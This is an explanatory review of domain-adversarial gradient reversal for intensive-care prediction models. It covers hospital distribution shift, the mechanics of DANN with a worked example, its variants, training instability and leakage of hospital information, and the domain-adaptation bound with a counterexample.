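# Gradient reversal for clinical time series: do hospital-invariant patient representations transfer to new hospitals?

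## Why prediction models lose accuracy at a new hospital

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's records to estimate the chance of some outcome, such as death in hospital or sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection. Intensive care units suit such models because staff there record so much about each patient. But a model that works well at the hospital whose data trained it (the source hospital) often does worse when used at another (the target hospital). Gradient reversal is one proposed remedy. It trains a neural network to predict the outcome while removing from its internal summary of the patient any information that would reveal the hospital. Researchers call a group of patients whose data share one distribution a domain, which in this field is usually one hospital or database.

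### One patient's record

*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient in a Boston intensive care unit. Over the last hours of the stay, the patient's mean blood pressure fell from 75 to 52 mmHg, well under the usual target of 65, even though staff were giving norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The lungs passed less and less oxygen into the blood despite a ventilator. The model had estimated a 95% risk of death, and the patient died.

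The model's input represents this patient as a grid with 48 hourly columns and one row per variable. The variables are blood pressure, a coma score, laboratory measurements of creatinine and bilirubin, platelet count, oxygen ratios, and the dose of each blood-pressure drug. Age, type of admission and existing illnesses are included separately as fixed values. The label is whether the patient died or survived.

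Much of the grid has no new measurements, since laboratory values may arrive only once or twice a day. Even temperature has gaps. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, a study of 24,517 stays, patients aged 65 and over had about 12 temperature readings in their first 24 hours, and about 61% of those hours had none. Pardo and colleagues carry the last known laboratory value forward and enter zero where staff ordered no drug. Other researchers fill the gaps differently, and some give the network the pattern of gaps as a separate input.

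Most of the research uses a handful of public databases:

- MIMIC holds records from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV starts in 2008, so the two overlap.
- eICU combines stays from 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.
- AmsterdamUMCdb comes from a university hospital in the Netherlands and consists mostly of surgical admissions.
- HiRID comes from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. It has very frequent measurements but lacks some basic fields, such as the type of admission.
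- PhysioNet 2019 is a set of hourly US records, released for a public contest in predicting sepsis early.

### Ranking patients and estimating risk

Prediction models are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the outcome receives a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. AUROC measures discrimination, which here means the ability to rank patients by risk, not unfair treatment. Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates.

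Suppose a unit has ten patients and two of them die. A model predicted risks of 80% and 50% for the two who died, and 60%, 40%, 40%, 30%, 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% for the eight who survived. Of the sixteen possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died in fifteen, so its AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. The exception is the pair with risks of 50% and 60%. The ten risks add up to four expected deaths, twice the number that occurred. Halving every risk would correct the total but leave the AUROC at 0.94, because the patients would stay in the same order.

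After retraining on local data, the mortality models of Pardo and colleagues reached AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.986 in four databases, but their raw predicted risks were far too close together to be read as probabilities without correction. A small local sample is often enough to make such a correction. However, a correction that keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk cannot repair a loss of discrimination, which changes to training, including gradient reversal, are mainly meant to prevent.

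### Three ways in which hospitals differ

Under covariate shift, the patients differ but the link between their data and the outcome stays the same. For example, a surgical unit admits more people straight from the operating theatre than a medical unit does. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared MIMIC-IV, which comes from Boston, with surgical and anaesthetic intensive care at the university hospital in Dresden, Germany. Some links held in both places, including the one between heart rate and death. The risk of death was lowest at 70 to 80 beats a minute and rose on either side, so what a model learns about heart rate in Boston also holds in Dresden. Under pure covariate shift, a model can still lose accuracy if the target hospital has many patients of a kind that the source hospital rarely treated.

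*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 time-varying measurements across three databases. In samples this large, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the sizes of the differences are more informative. HiRID differed from MIMIC-IV by a medium or large amount on 18 measurements and from eICU on 16, while the two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, differed that much on only seven. These comparisons cover only the inputs, so they don't show whether the relationship between the measurements and sepsis also changes, which would be a harder problem than covariate shift.

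Label shift is a difference between hospitals in how common the outcome is. In the data of Bohlen and colleagues, 7.3% of the Boston patients died in intensive care, against 5.7% in Dresden. If that were the only difference, and both the patients who died and the survivors looked alike in the two places, a Boston model would rank Dresden's patients as well as Boston's, since AUROC depends only on the distribution of scores within each of those two groups. But its predicted risks would be too high for Dresden. Adjusting the odds for the lower death rate turns a Boston risk of 20% into about 16% in Dresden.

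Measurement-process shift is a difference between hospitals in what staff measure, how often, and how they record it. Lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, was missing for 40% of patients in Boston and 0.3% in Dresden, while respiratory rate was missing for 0.2% in Boston and 42% in Dresden. For the oxygen content of inhaled air, Dresden's staff probably enter 21%, the figure for room air, when a patient is not on a ventilator, which gives many of the healthier patients a low value. Models trained in Dresden associate low oxygen settings with survival, while models trained in Boston associate them with death, so the association a model learns at one hospital is reversed at the other.

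### Learning the hospital instead of the illness

Doctors often order tests because they are worried, so the order carries information. A blood test at three in the morning, for example, usually means that someone thought it could not wait. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) found that for 118 of 174 laboratory tests (68%), the time of the order predicted patients' survival better than the result did.

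A model trained on hospital records will use whether a test was ordered as a signal, and it should when applied at the same hospital. But test ordering also depends on local custom. If one unit measures lactate in everybody on arrival and another only in patients who look ill, the presence of a lactate value gives little information about a patient in the first unit and a good deal in the second.

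Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 Boston patients using three sets of inputs. The first contained mainly the latest value of each measurement, the second added trends and variability, and the third also included the timing and frequency of measurement. Pike tested all three versions on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital and on 43,878 patients at 204 eICU hospitals. Adding trends and variability improved predictions in both test groups, raising the AUROC in eICU from 0.790 to 0.819. Adding timing and frequency cut the log loss (an error score that penalizes confident mistakes) by 0.0056 in Boston but gave no clear benefit in eICU. When Pike weighted every eICU hospital equally instead of every patient, timing and frequency made predictions slightly worse.

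In the reverse experiment, models trained on eICU did gain from measurement timing and frequency when Pike moved them to Boston, even after cutting the training set to the size of the original Boston one. Pike thinks training across many hospitals lets a model learn how measurement patterns relate to illness without depending on one unit's customs. That is plausible, but eICU differs from the Boston data in more than its number of hospitals, so the experiment cannot settle it. The result does suggest a risk for any method that hides the hospital. How often staff measure a patient reflects both local custom and how sick the patient is, so a network that discards information about local custom may also lose some information about illness.

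### How large the loss is

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) made an early measurement of how accuracy changes at new hospitals in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*. They used the 46 eICU hospitals with at least 500 suitable stays, 50,106 stays in all, and summarised each patient's first day in 82 numbers. They trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals and tested it at each of the others. Cross-validation within the training hospitals gave an AUROC of 0.854 and a ratio of observed to expected deaths of almost exactly 1. At the held-out hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 and the ratio from 0.560 to 1.43. The model therefore predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred at one hospital and about 30% too few at another.

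Part of that spread must be chance, since a hospital with 500 stays has few deaths to rank. The average loss was also modest. The study most clearly shows that a model can do well on average and still do poorly at a particular hospital. In an early attempt at adaptation, the researchers also rescaled each new hospital's data by its own means and standard deviations, but saw no noticeable improvement.

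*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 tested their model at a hospital whose data had not been used to develop it. AUROC at the new hospital was lower by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases. In 5.5% it rose by more than 0.05, probably because the new patients were easier to rank. Of the validated studies, 83% used data from the American databases MIMIC or eICU, so these averages describe American hospitals far better than any others.

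Bohlen and colleagues found larger losses between Boston and Dresden. They reduced each patient to 28 routine measurements, averaged over a day, and trained six kinds of model in each city. For death in intensive care, the best model scored 0.897 when trained and tested in Dresden and 0.885 in Boston. Moving a model to the other city lowered its score by 0.061 to 0.115, depending on the type of model and the direction. For stays of a week or more, models trained in Boston lost 0.150 to 0.201 in Dresden, while models trained in Dresden lost 0.008 to 0.089 in Boston. Weaker transfer is to be expected here, because length of stay depends on bed availability and discharge policy as well as on the patient's condition.

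In that study, the more flexible models lost the most accuracy. A neural network had the largest drop in accuracy for predicting death in both directions of transfer, and logistic regression had the smallest. Gradient reversal is applied to neural networks, so it has to make up for a weakness that simpler models have to a lesser degree. However, two hospitals are weak evidence for a general rule, and averaging the data over a day removes the sequence that time-series networks are designed to use.

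Pardo and colleagues used a sequence model, and its accuracy varied unpredictably across new datasets. Their Boston mortality network, applied without changes to the last 48 hours of each stay, scored 0.834 in eICU and 0.868 in HiRID, but 0.489 in Amsterdam, no better than guessing. They checked units and variable definitions and attribute the drop to real differences in patients and measurement. Retraining on Amsterdam's own labelled data, starting from the Boston network, raised the score to 0.974, which shows that the Amsterdam records contained the information needed to predict mortality but the original network used it incorrectly.

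### What the target hospital can supply

What can be done about the loss depends on the data that the new hospital is able to offer.

A new hospital may have patient records but no outcome labels. Gradient reversal was invented for this setting, called unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a model is trained on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The setting suits sepsis better than mortality. A hospital with a few years of records normally knows which of its patients died, so labelling mortality takes little work. Sepsis is harder to label because someone has to work out from infections, treatments and organ function whether it occurred and at what hour.

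If a new hospital has labelled records, it can train its own model, adjust one trained elsewhere, or join in pooled training, which is ordinary training on the combined data of several hospitals. The best option depends largely on how much local data it has. In the sepsis experiments of Tranchellini and colleagues, networks trained elsewhere and used without change scored between 0.597 and 0.689, while networks trained on all of the target hospital's data scored between 0.701 and 0.767. Networks trained on only 5% of that data scored between 0.495 and 0.650.

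Estimates of how many local patients are enough vary widely. Johnson and colleagues found that a local model trained on 2,400 patients at their largest test hospital reached 0.796, still below the 0.849 of the model from other hospitals. Bohlen and colleagues found that a logistic regression needed only 500 Dresden patients to do better without the 55,832 Boston patients than with them, while a more flexible model needed about 4,250. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the outside data, which came from about two dozen American hospitals in Johnson's study and from a single hospital on another continent in Bohlen's.

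In the last setting, called domain generalization, a model is trained on data from several hospitals and then used at one that contributed none. This is the hardest of these settings and perhaps the most common in practice, since a vendor selling a sepsis alarm seldom has the buyer's records in advance. Researchers can later compare the model with an oracle, a model trained on the target hospital's own labelled data, to estimate roughly how much accuracy was lost in the move.

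## How gradient reversal trains a shared encoder

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) is the standard method for training a prediction model whose patient representations don't reveal the hospital. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) described it in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* and tested it on product reviews and photographs. Other researchers later applied it to patient records.

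### Three networks and two losses

A DANN has three parts. The encoder turns a patient's time series into a vector, called the representation. The outcome predictor uses the representation to estimate a risk, such as the risk of death. The domain classifier uses the same representation to estimate the probability that the patient came from one hospital rather than the other. After training, only the encoder and the outcome predictor are used.

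Each of the two output networks is trained to reduce a loss, which measures its error. Both losses use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The outcome loss, Y, is an average over the patients whose outcome is known. The domain loss, D, is the average over source patients plus the average over target patients. Calculating D requires only knowing which hospital each patient came from, so target patients can contribute to it without outcome labels.

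Let θ stand for the encoder's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), φ for the outcome predictor's weights and ψ for the domain classifier's. The objective is then

E(θ, φ, ψ) = Y(θ, φ) − λ D(θ, ψ)

Training aims to minimize E over θ and φ while maximizing it over ψ. The domain loss D enters E with a minus sign, so maximizing E over ψ minimizes D. The domain classifier therefore gets better at identifying the hospital, while the encoder learns features that make this harder but still predict the outcome. The weight λ sets how much outcome accuracy the encoder may give up to make the hospital harder to identify.

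With a step size μ, the three sets of weights change as follows:

- outcome predictor: φ ← φ − μ ∂Y/∂φ
- domain classifier: ψ ← ψ − μ ∂D/∂ψ
- encoder: θ ← θ − μ (∂Y/∂θ − λ ∂D/∂θ)

Each ∂ term is a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a loss grows as the weights change. The first two rules are ordinary training steps, and the encoder's rule differs only in the minus sign before λ. Without that sign, training would make the hospital easier for the domain classifier to identify from the representation.

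Standard software computes gradients by backpropagation, working backwards from the loss through each layer, and adds them where two branches meet. Ganin and colleagues get a subtraction instead by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. They call it a "pseudo-function" because a real function that leaves its input unchanged has a derivative of 1, not −1. An earlier version of the work, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), builds λ into the layer, which multiplies the gradient by −λ. With this convention, λ affects only the encoder, and the domain classifier trains at the full learning rate.

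### One training step by hand

An encoder with a single weight can show what λ does. Suppose it computes z = w·x, with w = 1, and a patient's input is x = 2, so z = 2. The outcome predictor estimates the patient's risk of death as σ(0.5z), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The domain classifier estimates the probability that the patient came from hospital 1 as σ(z). The patient came from hospital 1 and died, so both labels are 1. The step size is 0.1.

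The predicted risk of death is σ(1) = 0.731. The gradient of the predictor's loss with respect to w is the prediction minus the label, times the predictor's weight, times x, or (0.731 − 1) × 0.5 × 2 = −0.269. This is negative, so ordinary training would raise w. The domain classifier outputs σ(2) = 0.881, and the gradient of its loss with respect to w is (0.881 − 1) × 1 × 2 = −0.238, so raising w would also reduce the domain classifier's loss.

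With λ = 0.5, the reversal layer turns −0.238 into +0.119. Adding the outcome gradient gives −0.150, so w rises to 1.015. With λ = 2, the reversed gradient is +0.477, the sum is +0.208, and w falls to 0.979. This second update makes the prediction worse. If the two output networks stayed the same, the predicted risk for this patient, who died, would drop from 0.731 to 0.727. The sum changes sign at λ = 1.13, and at λ = 1 the reversed gradient cancels 89% of the outcome gradient.

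Even with λ = 0.5, the step makes the hospital slightly easier to identify. The outcome gradient is stronger than the reversed domain gradient, so w rises to 1.015 and the domain classifier's probability for the correct hospital increases from 0.881 to 0.884.

The conflict arises because a high z indicates both death and hospital 1. If the same patient had died at the other hospital, the domain gradient would have been +1.762, the reversed gradient would have had the same sign as the outcome gradient, and w would have risen to 1.115 with λ = 0.5. A real encoder has thousands of weights, so training can often remove information about the hospital while keeping information about the outcome. It cannot do so when the outcome is much more common at one hospital, which is one reason even perfect alignment can fail.

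### Setting λ

Early in training, the domain classifier's guesses are mostly noise. For their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues therefore started λ at zero and raised it along the curve

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. The curve climbs quickly, to 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. They applied it only to the encoder, and they did not tune the 10 that sets its steepness. Each batch of 128 images was half source and half target, which stops the domain classifier from scoring well by always naming the bigger group.

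A ceiling of 1 for λ is a convention, and the best value depends on the data. It is hard to choose because the usual method, trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best at the target, needs outcome labels that the target lacks. For their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues tried nine values between 0.01 and 1 and compared them by reverse validation. For each value, they trained a model from source to target and used it to label the target data. They then trained a second model in the opposite direction, treating those predicted labels as true, and measured its error on held-out source data. They chose the λ with the lowest error.

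Reverse validation can, at least in principle, fail to detect when the first model matches one hospital's sicker patients with the other's healthier patients. The second model may repeat the mistake in reverse and still score well on the source data.

The gains in Ganin and colleagues' original experiments varied widely. On photographs of house numbers, with computer-generated digits as the source, DANN closed almost 80% of the gap between a network trained only on the source and one trained on labelled target data. On product reviews, DANN did better than the same network without reversal in nine of twelve transfers between product types, but the average gain over all twelve was only 0.2 percentage points.

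### Encoders for time series

Hospital stays vary in length and the order of events matters, so the first adversarial models for intensive care records used recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time and keep a running summary called the hidden state. *Variational Recurrent Adversarial Deep Domain Adaptation* (Purushotham, Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) tested two of these models. The simpler one, R-DANN, is a standard DANN with an LSTM, a common recurrent network, as its encoder.

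Their main model, VRADA, uses a variational recurrent network. At each time step, a small network takes the current measurements and the hidden state and produces the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the model draws a vector. A decoder then rebuilds the measurements from that vector. The training objective adds a reconstruction loss to Y and −λD. This loss covers patients from both domains, so the encoder has to keep information about the patient's course that predicting the source labels alone might not require. Reconstruction partly conflicts with hospital invariance, because a hospital's measuring habits are part of what the decoder has to rebuild. VRADA did better than the simpler models in its designers' own tests, which were mostly of transfer between age groups.

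Wilson, Doppa and Cook (2020), in *Multi-Source Deep Domain Adaptation with Weak Supervision for Time-Series Sensor Data*, replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, which slides short filters along the time axis. Their model, CoDATS, then averages each filter's output over the whole series, so the representation is the same size for a stay of any length. They tested it on data from motion sensors worn or held by volunteers, treating each person as a domain and using ten random pairs of people from each of four datasets. The figures below are average accuracies on the target person, in percent.

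| Dataset | Convolutional network, no adaptation | R-DANN | VRADA | CoDATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR (activities) | 69.2 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 88.4 |
| HHAR (activities, mixed phones) | 64.8 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 88.3 |
| WISDM AR (activities) | 56.8 | 48.3 | 61.2 | 70.0 |
| uWave (hand gestures) | 91.0 | 48.4 | 19.7 | 94.3 |

CoDATS beat both recurrent models on average in every dataset, and each training step took about a fifth of R-DANN's time and 6% of VRADA's. On the gesture data, however, most of the advantage came from the encoder. The convolutional network scored 91.0 without any adaptation, far above both recurrent models with it, and gradient reversal added only 3.3 points, compared with 13 to 24 on the other datasets. Comparing two adversarial models with different encoders therefore shows the effect of gradient reversal much less clearly than comparing the same encoder with and without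 it. Motion sensors also give evenly spaced readings, so these results may not carry over to hospital records, which have many gaps.

Another choice is where in the series to attach the domain classifier. Purushotham and colleagues attach it to the vector from the last time step, which the outcome predictor also uses. That suits a model that makes one prediction per stay, but a sepsis alarm makes a new prediction every hour, so its hidden states need to be similar across hospitals at every hour. When the classifier is attached at every hour, however, only patients with long stays contribute to the late hours. If one hospital discharges patients sooner, the classifier then compares different kinds of patients. Averaging over time, as CoDATS does, avoids having to choose a time step but discards the order in which the filters responded.

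Wilson and colleagues point out that gradients in recurrent encoders tend to shrink as they propagate back through many time steps, so a reversed gradient that starts at hour 48 may barely change how the network treats hour 2. The outcome gradient shrinks in the same way.

### Gaps that reveal the hospital

Many models for hospital records use missingness flags, extra inputs that record whether each value was measured or filled in. The flags help prediction within one hospital, but they can also reveal which hospital the data came from.

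The comparison of Boston and Dresden by Bohlen and colleagues shows how easily a patient's city can be guessed from missing data alone. Respiratory rate was often missing in Dresden and almost never in Boston, so a rule that guesses Dresden whenever it is missing, and Boston otherwise, would be right for about 71% of patients in a sample drawn equally from the two cities.

Leaving out the flags does not remove this information. Carrying the last laboratory value forward creates flat stretches whose length shows how often the hospital repeats the test, and filling gaps with an average creates exact repeats. Purushotham and colleagues used coarse time steps, one per day over four days for patients with respiratory failure and one every two hours over the first day in a second task. Coarse steps leave fewer gaps to fill and blur the differences in measuring frequency, but they also blur the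 course of the illness.

When the input includes flags, the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to ignore the measuring pattern, including the parts that reflect illness. Pike's results suggest that this does little harm with one source hospital and more with many.

### Two hospitals or many

The original domain classifier separates two groups. With several source hospitals, a model can use either a separate binary classifier to distinguish each source from the target, or a single classifier with one output per hospital. CoDATS uses a single classifier with n + 1 outputs for n sources and one target. For a database like eICU, this means one classifier instead of more than 200.

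Wilson and colleagues found that adaptation helped most when there were few source people. The network without adaptation improved steadily as more were added, because more people cover more ways of walking or climbing stairs. CoDATS lost a little accuracy on one dataset as sources were added, and noticeably more on another once there were over 20. They suggest that a few people move so unusually that a representation common to everybody must lose useful detail. The same could happen with a database of many hospitals that includes a few very specialised units, though the motion data don't test that.

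*CALDA* (2021), a later paper by the same researchers, adds a second mechanism that pulls together the representations of examples with the same label from different source domains and pushes apart those with different labels. For hospitals, this would bring the representations of patients who died in Boston closer to those of patients who died in Bern. It trains the encoder to keep the differences that matter for the outcome, whereas the domain classifier only trains it to remove differences between hospitals.

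### Other ways to measure and match

When the domain classifier separates two hospitals almost perfectly, its gradient nearly disappears. In the worked example, the gradient with respect to z was −0.119 at z = 2. At z = 8, the classifier would assign 99.97% probability to the correct hospital, and the gradient would be about −0.0003. The encoder would then receive almost no signal when the hospitals differ most, and reversing or enlarging such a small gradient does not help much.

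Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replaced the domain classifier with a critic, a network that gives each representation a score instead of a probability. The critic is trained to maximize the average score of source patients minus the average score of target patients. If the critic's slope never exceeds 1, the largest possible difference equals the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one group must move to match the other. The encoder is trained to reduce both this distance and the outcome loss. The critic's slope stays near 1 however far apart the groups are, so the gradient doesn't fade.

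To hold the critic's slope near 1, Shen and colleagues add a penalty whenever it departs from 1 at a source representation, a target representation or a random point on the line between the two. They also train the critic for several steps before each encoder step, so that its estimate of the distance is up to date. These changes require more computation and add two settings to choose, the size of the penalty and the number of critic steps.

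Another weakness of DANN is that it matches whole hospitals without regard to outcome. The overall distributions could coincide even if the representations of patients who died in Boston overlap with those of patients who survived in Dresden. Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* with CDAN, which multiplies every entry of the representation by every predicted class probability and gives the products to the domain classifier. If the representation is (1.2, −0.4) and the predicted risk of death is 75%, the classifier receives (0.9, −0.3) for death and (0.3, −0.1) for survival. It can then detect differences between likely deaths at the two hospitals, even if the hospitals match overall.

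The product is large when there are many classes, so Long and colleagues compress it randomly when it exceeds 4,096 entries. A model that predicts death or survival would exceed that limit only if it used more than 2,048 numbers per patient. They also offer a version that weights each patient by 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so patients with confident predictions count more. With two classes, the weight ranges only from 1.5 for a predicted risk of 50% to 2 for a certain prediction, so it has little effect in most clinical uses.

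CDAN depends on the predictions being roughly right at the target hospital, where nobody has checked them. Rare outcomes are also a problem because when most patients have a predicted risk of a few percent, the death part of the product is close to zero for them, so the domain classifier learns mainly about survivors.

A hospital may know its overall death rate even without outcome labels for individual patients. Wilson and colleagues extended CoDATS to use this kind of information by penalising the model when its average prediction strays from the target's overall label proportions. This raised accuracy from 70.0% to 75.8% on the WISDM AR data and made little difference or slightly lowered it on the HHAR and uWave data. The method can help only where label proportions differ between domains, and it would be easy to try in a hospital that knows its death rate.

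Recent designs also train the encoder and the predictor in separate stages. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, first train the encoder on unlabelled data from both domains, using a domain classifier and a rule that two altered copies of the same image should have similar representations. They then freeze the encoder and fit the predictor to the labelled source data. The outcome gradient never reaches the encoder, so it cannot conflict with the domain gradient as it does in the worked example. But the encoder also receives no signal about which details matter for the outcome. They tested the method only on images.

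### Unstable training

Ordinary training minimizes one loss, but in adversarial training one network tries to decrease a loss while another tries to increase it, and the two can circle around the solution without reaching it. In the simplest case, one player chooses a to make the product a·b small and the other chooses b to make it large, with a balance point at a = b = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step moves them about 0.5% further from that point, and after 1,000 steps they are roughly 145 times as far away as they began. Losses in practice usually have some curvature that damps this motion, but the tendency to oscillate remains.

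Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. In *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, Wilson and Cook (2018) describe similar failures in generative adversarial networks, which create images through a contest between two networks, but judge that the usual remedies are seldom needed in domain adaptation methods that do not generate data. However, *BLIND* (2022), a study of removing demographic bias from language models, reports that adversarial training was "highly unstable and impractical" in its setting. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), on speech synthesis, cites an earlier finding that a single outlier can send a very large gradient through the reversal layer, and that capping the gradient's size prevents this. Intensive care records contain many outliers, including typing errors, so the cap seems a sensible precaution for them.

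In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an LSTM encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which an earlier project had inferred from location and dialect. The model still learned the sentiment task at λ = 3, but at λ = 5 its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Adding domain classifiers had a similar effect. With five, the model made no progress on the sentiment task for the first five rounds of training, and with ten it could not learn the task.

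### Hospital information that remains

A domain classifier may score no better than chance because the encoder has removed information about the hospital from the representation, or because the classifier is too simple to detect it. Suppose hospital A's patients have representations of −1 or +1 in equal numbers, and all of hospital B's patients have 0. The averages are the same, so a linear classifier finds no useful trend, while one with a hidden layer can separate the hospitals perfectly. For this reason, the theory behind DANN requires the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the outcome predictor. Ganin and colleagues mostly used two hidden layers of 1,024 units and admit that the choice was arbitrary.

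A new classifier can recover domain information from an encoder even if it is no more flexible than the domain classifier used in training. Elazar and Goldberg froze an encoder whose domain classifier predicted the author's race with 49.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and trained a new classifier of the same design on its representations. The new classifier reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in adversarial training. Without gradient reversal, the accuracy was 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information but not all of it. This is probably because the encoder only has to fool the current domain classifier at each step of training. That classifier has to keep adapting as the representations change, while a new classifier trains on fixed ones.

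They then tried to strengthen the domain classifier. Hidden layers of up to 8,000 units helped with some attributes but not others. Using five domain classifiers at once reduced the recovery of race to 54.8%, but no setting removed it completely. Results were worse when race and sentiment were correlated, with 80% of positive tweets from one group and 80% of negative tweets from the other. In that case, larger domain classifiers left more information behind than the standard one. Hospitals with different death rates create the same kind of correlation, though usually a milder one. Swapping parts between encoders showed that most of the leakage came from the recurrent network rather than the word representations that fed it, so recurrent encoders of patient records call for care.

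In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained an encoder on unlabelled chest X-rays from two American institutions, with and without gradient reversal. A newly trained linear classifier could tell the two institutions apart 98.9% of the time without reversal and 85.0% of the time with it. A linear classifier finds only the simplest differences, so the encoder probably retains more information about the institution than the 85.0% accuracy reflects. They used a mild reversal weight of 0.2, which they chose by trying several values with one random seed.

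Hiding part of the source did not reliably improve the diagnosis of pneumonia. On a third dataset, the average AUROC over three runs fell from 0.780 to 0.724, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.020 to 0.096. With so much variation, three runs are too few to tell whether the average really fell, but they suggest that one successful run of an adversarial model is weak evidence. On another test set the AUROC rose from 0.731 to 0.800, but that set had only eight patients with pneumonia.

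Some of the information that remains may also be useful. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that predicts diagnosis codes from health records and splits each patient's representation into a facility-specific part and a remainder. Deleting the facility-specific part lowered the model's recall at the target facilities. In a mental health setting, it also lowered the predicted probability of one anxiety diagnosis from 0.251 to 0.159, while the probability of high blood pressure barely changed. The researchers did not retrain the predictor after the deletion, and a predictor that loses part of its input tends to get worse whatever that part contained. The drop therefore shows that the model was using facility information, but a model trained without it from the start might have done as well.

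## What theory promises, and when alignment must fail

Hiding which hospital a patient came from is useful only if the model then predicts accurately at a new hospital. The usual argument that it does rests on a theorem from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). The theorem states that a model's error at the target hospital is at most the sum of its error at the source hospital, the distance between the two hospitals' data, and the error of the best single predictor for both. Gradient reversal lowers the source error and the distance, but it can also raise the error of the best single predictor, and detecting that rise requires outcome labels from the target hospital.

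### The upper bound

In this theory, a predictor answers yes or no for each patient, and its error is the share of patients it gets wrong. The theorem covers a fixed class of predictors, such as all the functions that one network design can compute. For every predictor h in the class,

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½d + J

Here e_T and e_S are the target and source errors, d is the distance, and J is the lowest sum of the two errors that any single predictor in the class can reach. Ben-David and colleagues write J as λ, but this λ is unrelated to the one that weights the reversed gradient.

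The distance d depends on how differently pairs of predictors disagree at the source and at the target. If two predictors in the class give different answers for 4% of source patients and 19% of target patients, the gap is 15 percentage points, and ½d is the largest such gap over all pairs. This matters because we can only use source labels to check predictors on source patients. Two predictors may agree on nearly all source patients but disagree on many target patients, and at most one of them can be right about each patient they disagree on.

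The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the best joint predictor.

- The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target patients on whom h and h* disagree.
- That share is at most their disagreement at the source plus ½d, by the definition of the distance.
- Their disagreement at the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up leaves the source error of h, ½d and the two errors of h*, which together make J.

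Ben-David and colleagues also showed how to estimate a simpler version of the distance from unlabelled data, by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals apart. If its error rates on source and target patients add up to s, the distance is 2(1 − s). A classifier that only guesses gives s = 1 and a distance of 0, while a perfect one gives s = 0 and a distance of 2. In DANN, the domain classifier estimates this distance while the encoder learns to shrink it.

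With a finite number of patients, the bound needs another term for sampling error. For a logistic regression on 82 inputs, as in the study by Johnson and colleagues, this term is about 0.78 at 95% confidence with 50,000 unlabelled patients from each hospital. No error rate can exceed 1, and the term is larger for neural networks because they are much more flexible. The bound therefore rarely guarantees anything useful about a clinical model, and is more useful as a list of the quantities that matter.

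### How hiding the hospital can raise J

If J is large, no predictor does well at both hospitals, and training on the source cannot produce a good one for the target. J is plausibly small for raw hospital records, because a flexible predictor could recognise each hospital by its measuring habits and apply different rules in each. For example, it could treat a low oxygen setting as a good sign in Dresden and a bad sign in Boston. Gradient reversal removes the information the predictor would need to tell the hospitals apart.

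*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single measurement, x. In terms of patients, x lies between −1 and 0 at the source hospital, and patients with x above −½ die. At the target hospital, x lies between 1 and 2, and patients with x below 1½ die. The rule "dies if x is between −½ and 1½" is right for every patient at both hospitals, so J is 0.

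An encoder that adds 1 to every negative value and subtracts 1 from every positive one spreads the representations evenly between 0 and 1 at both hospitals, so no domain classifier can do better than guess. But patients with a representation of 0.7 die at the source and survive at the target. Any prediction for a given representation is wrong at exactly one hospital, so a predictor's two error rates always add up to 1, and one that is perfect at the source is wrong about every target patient.

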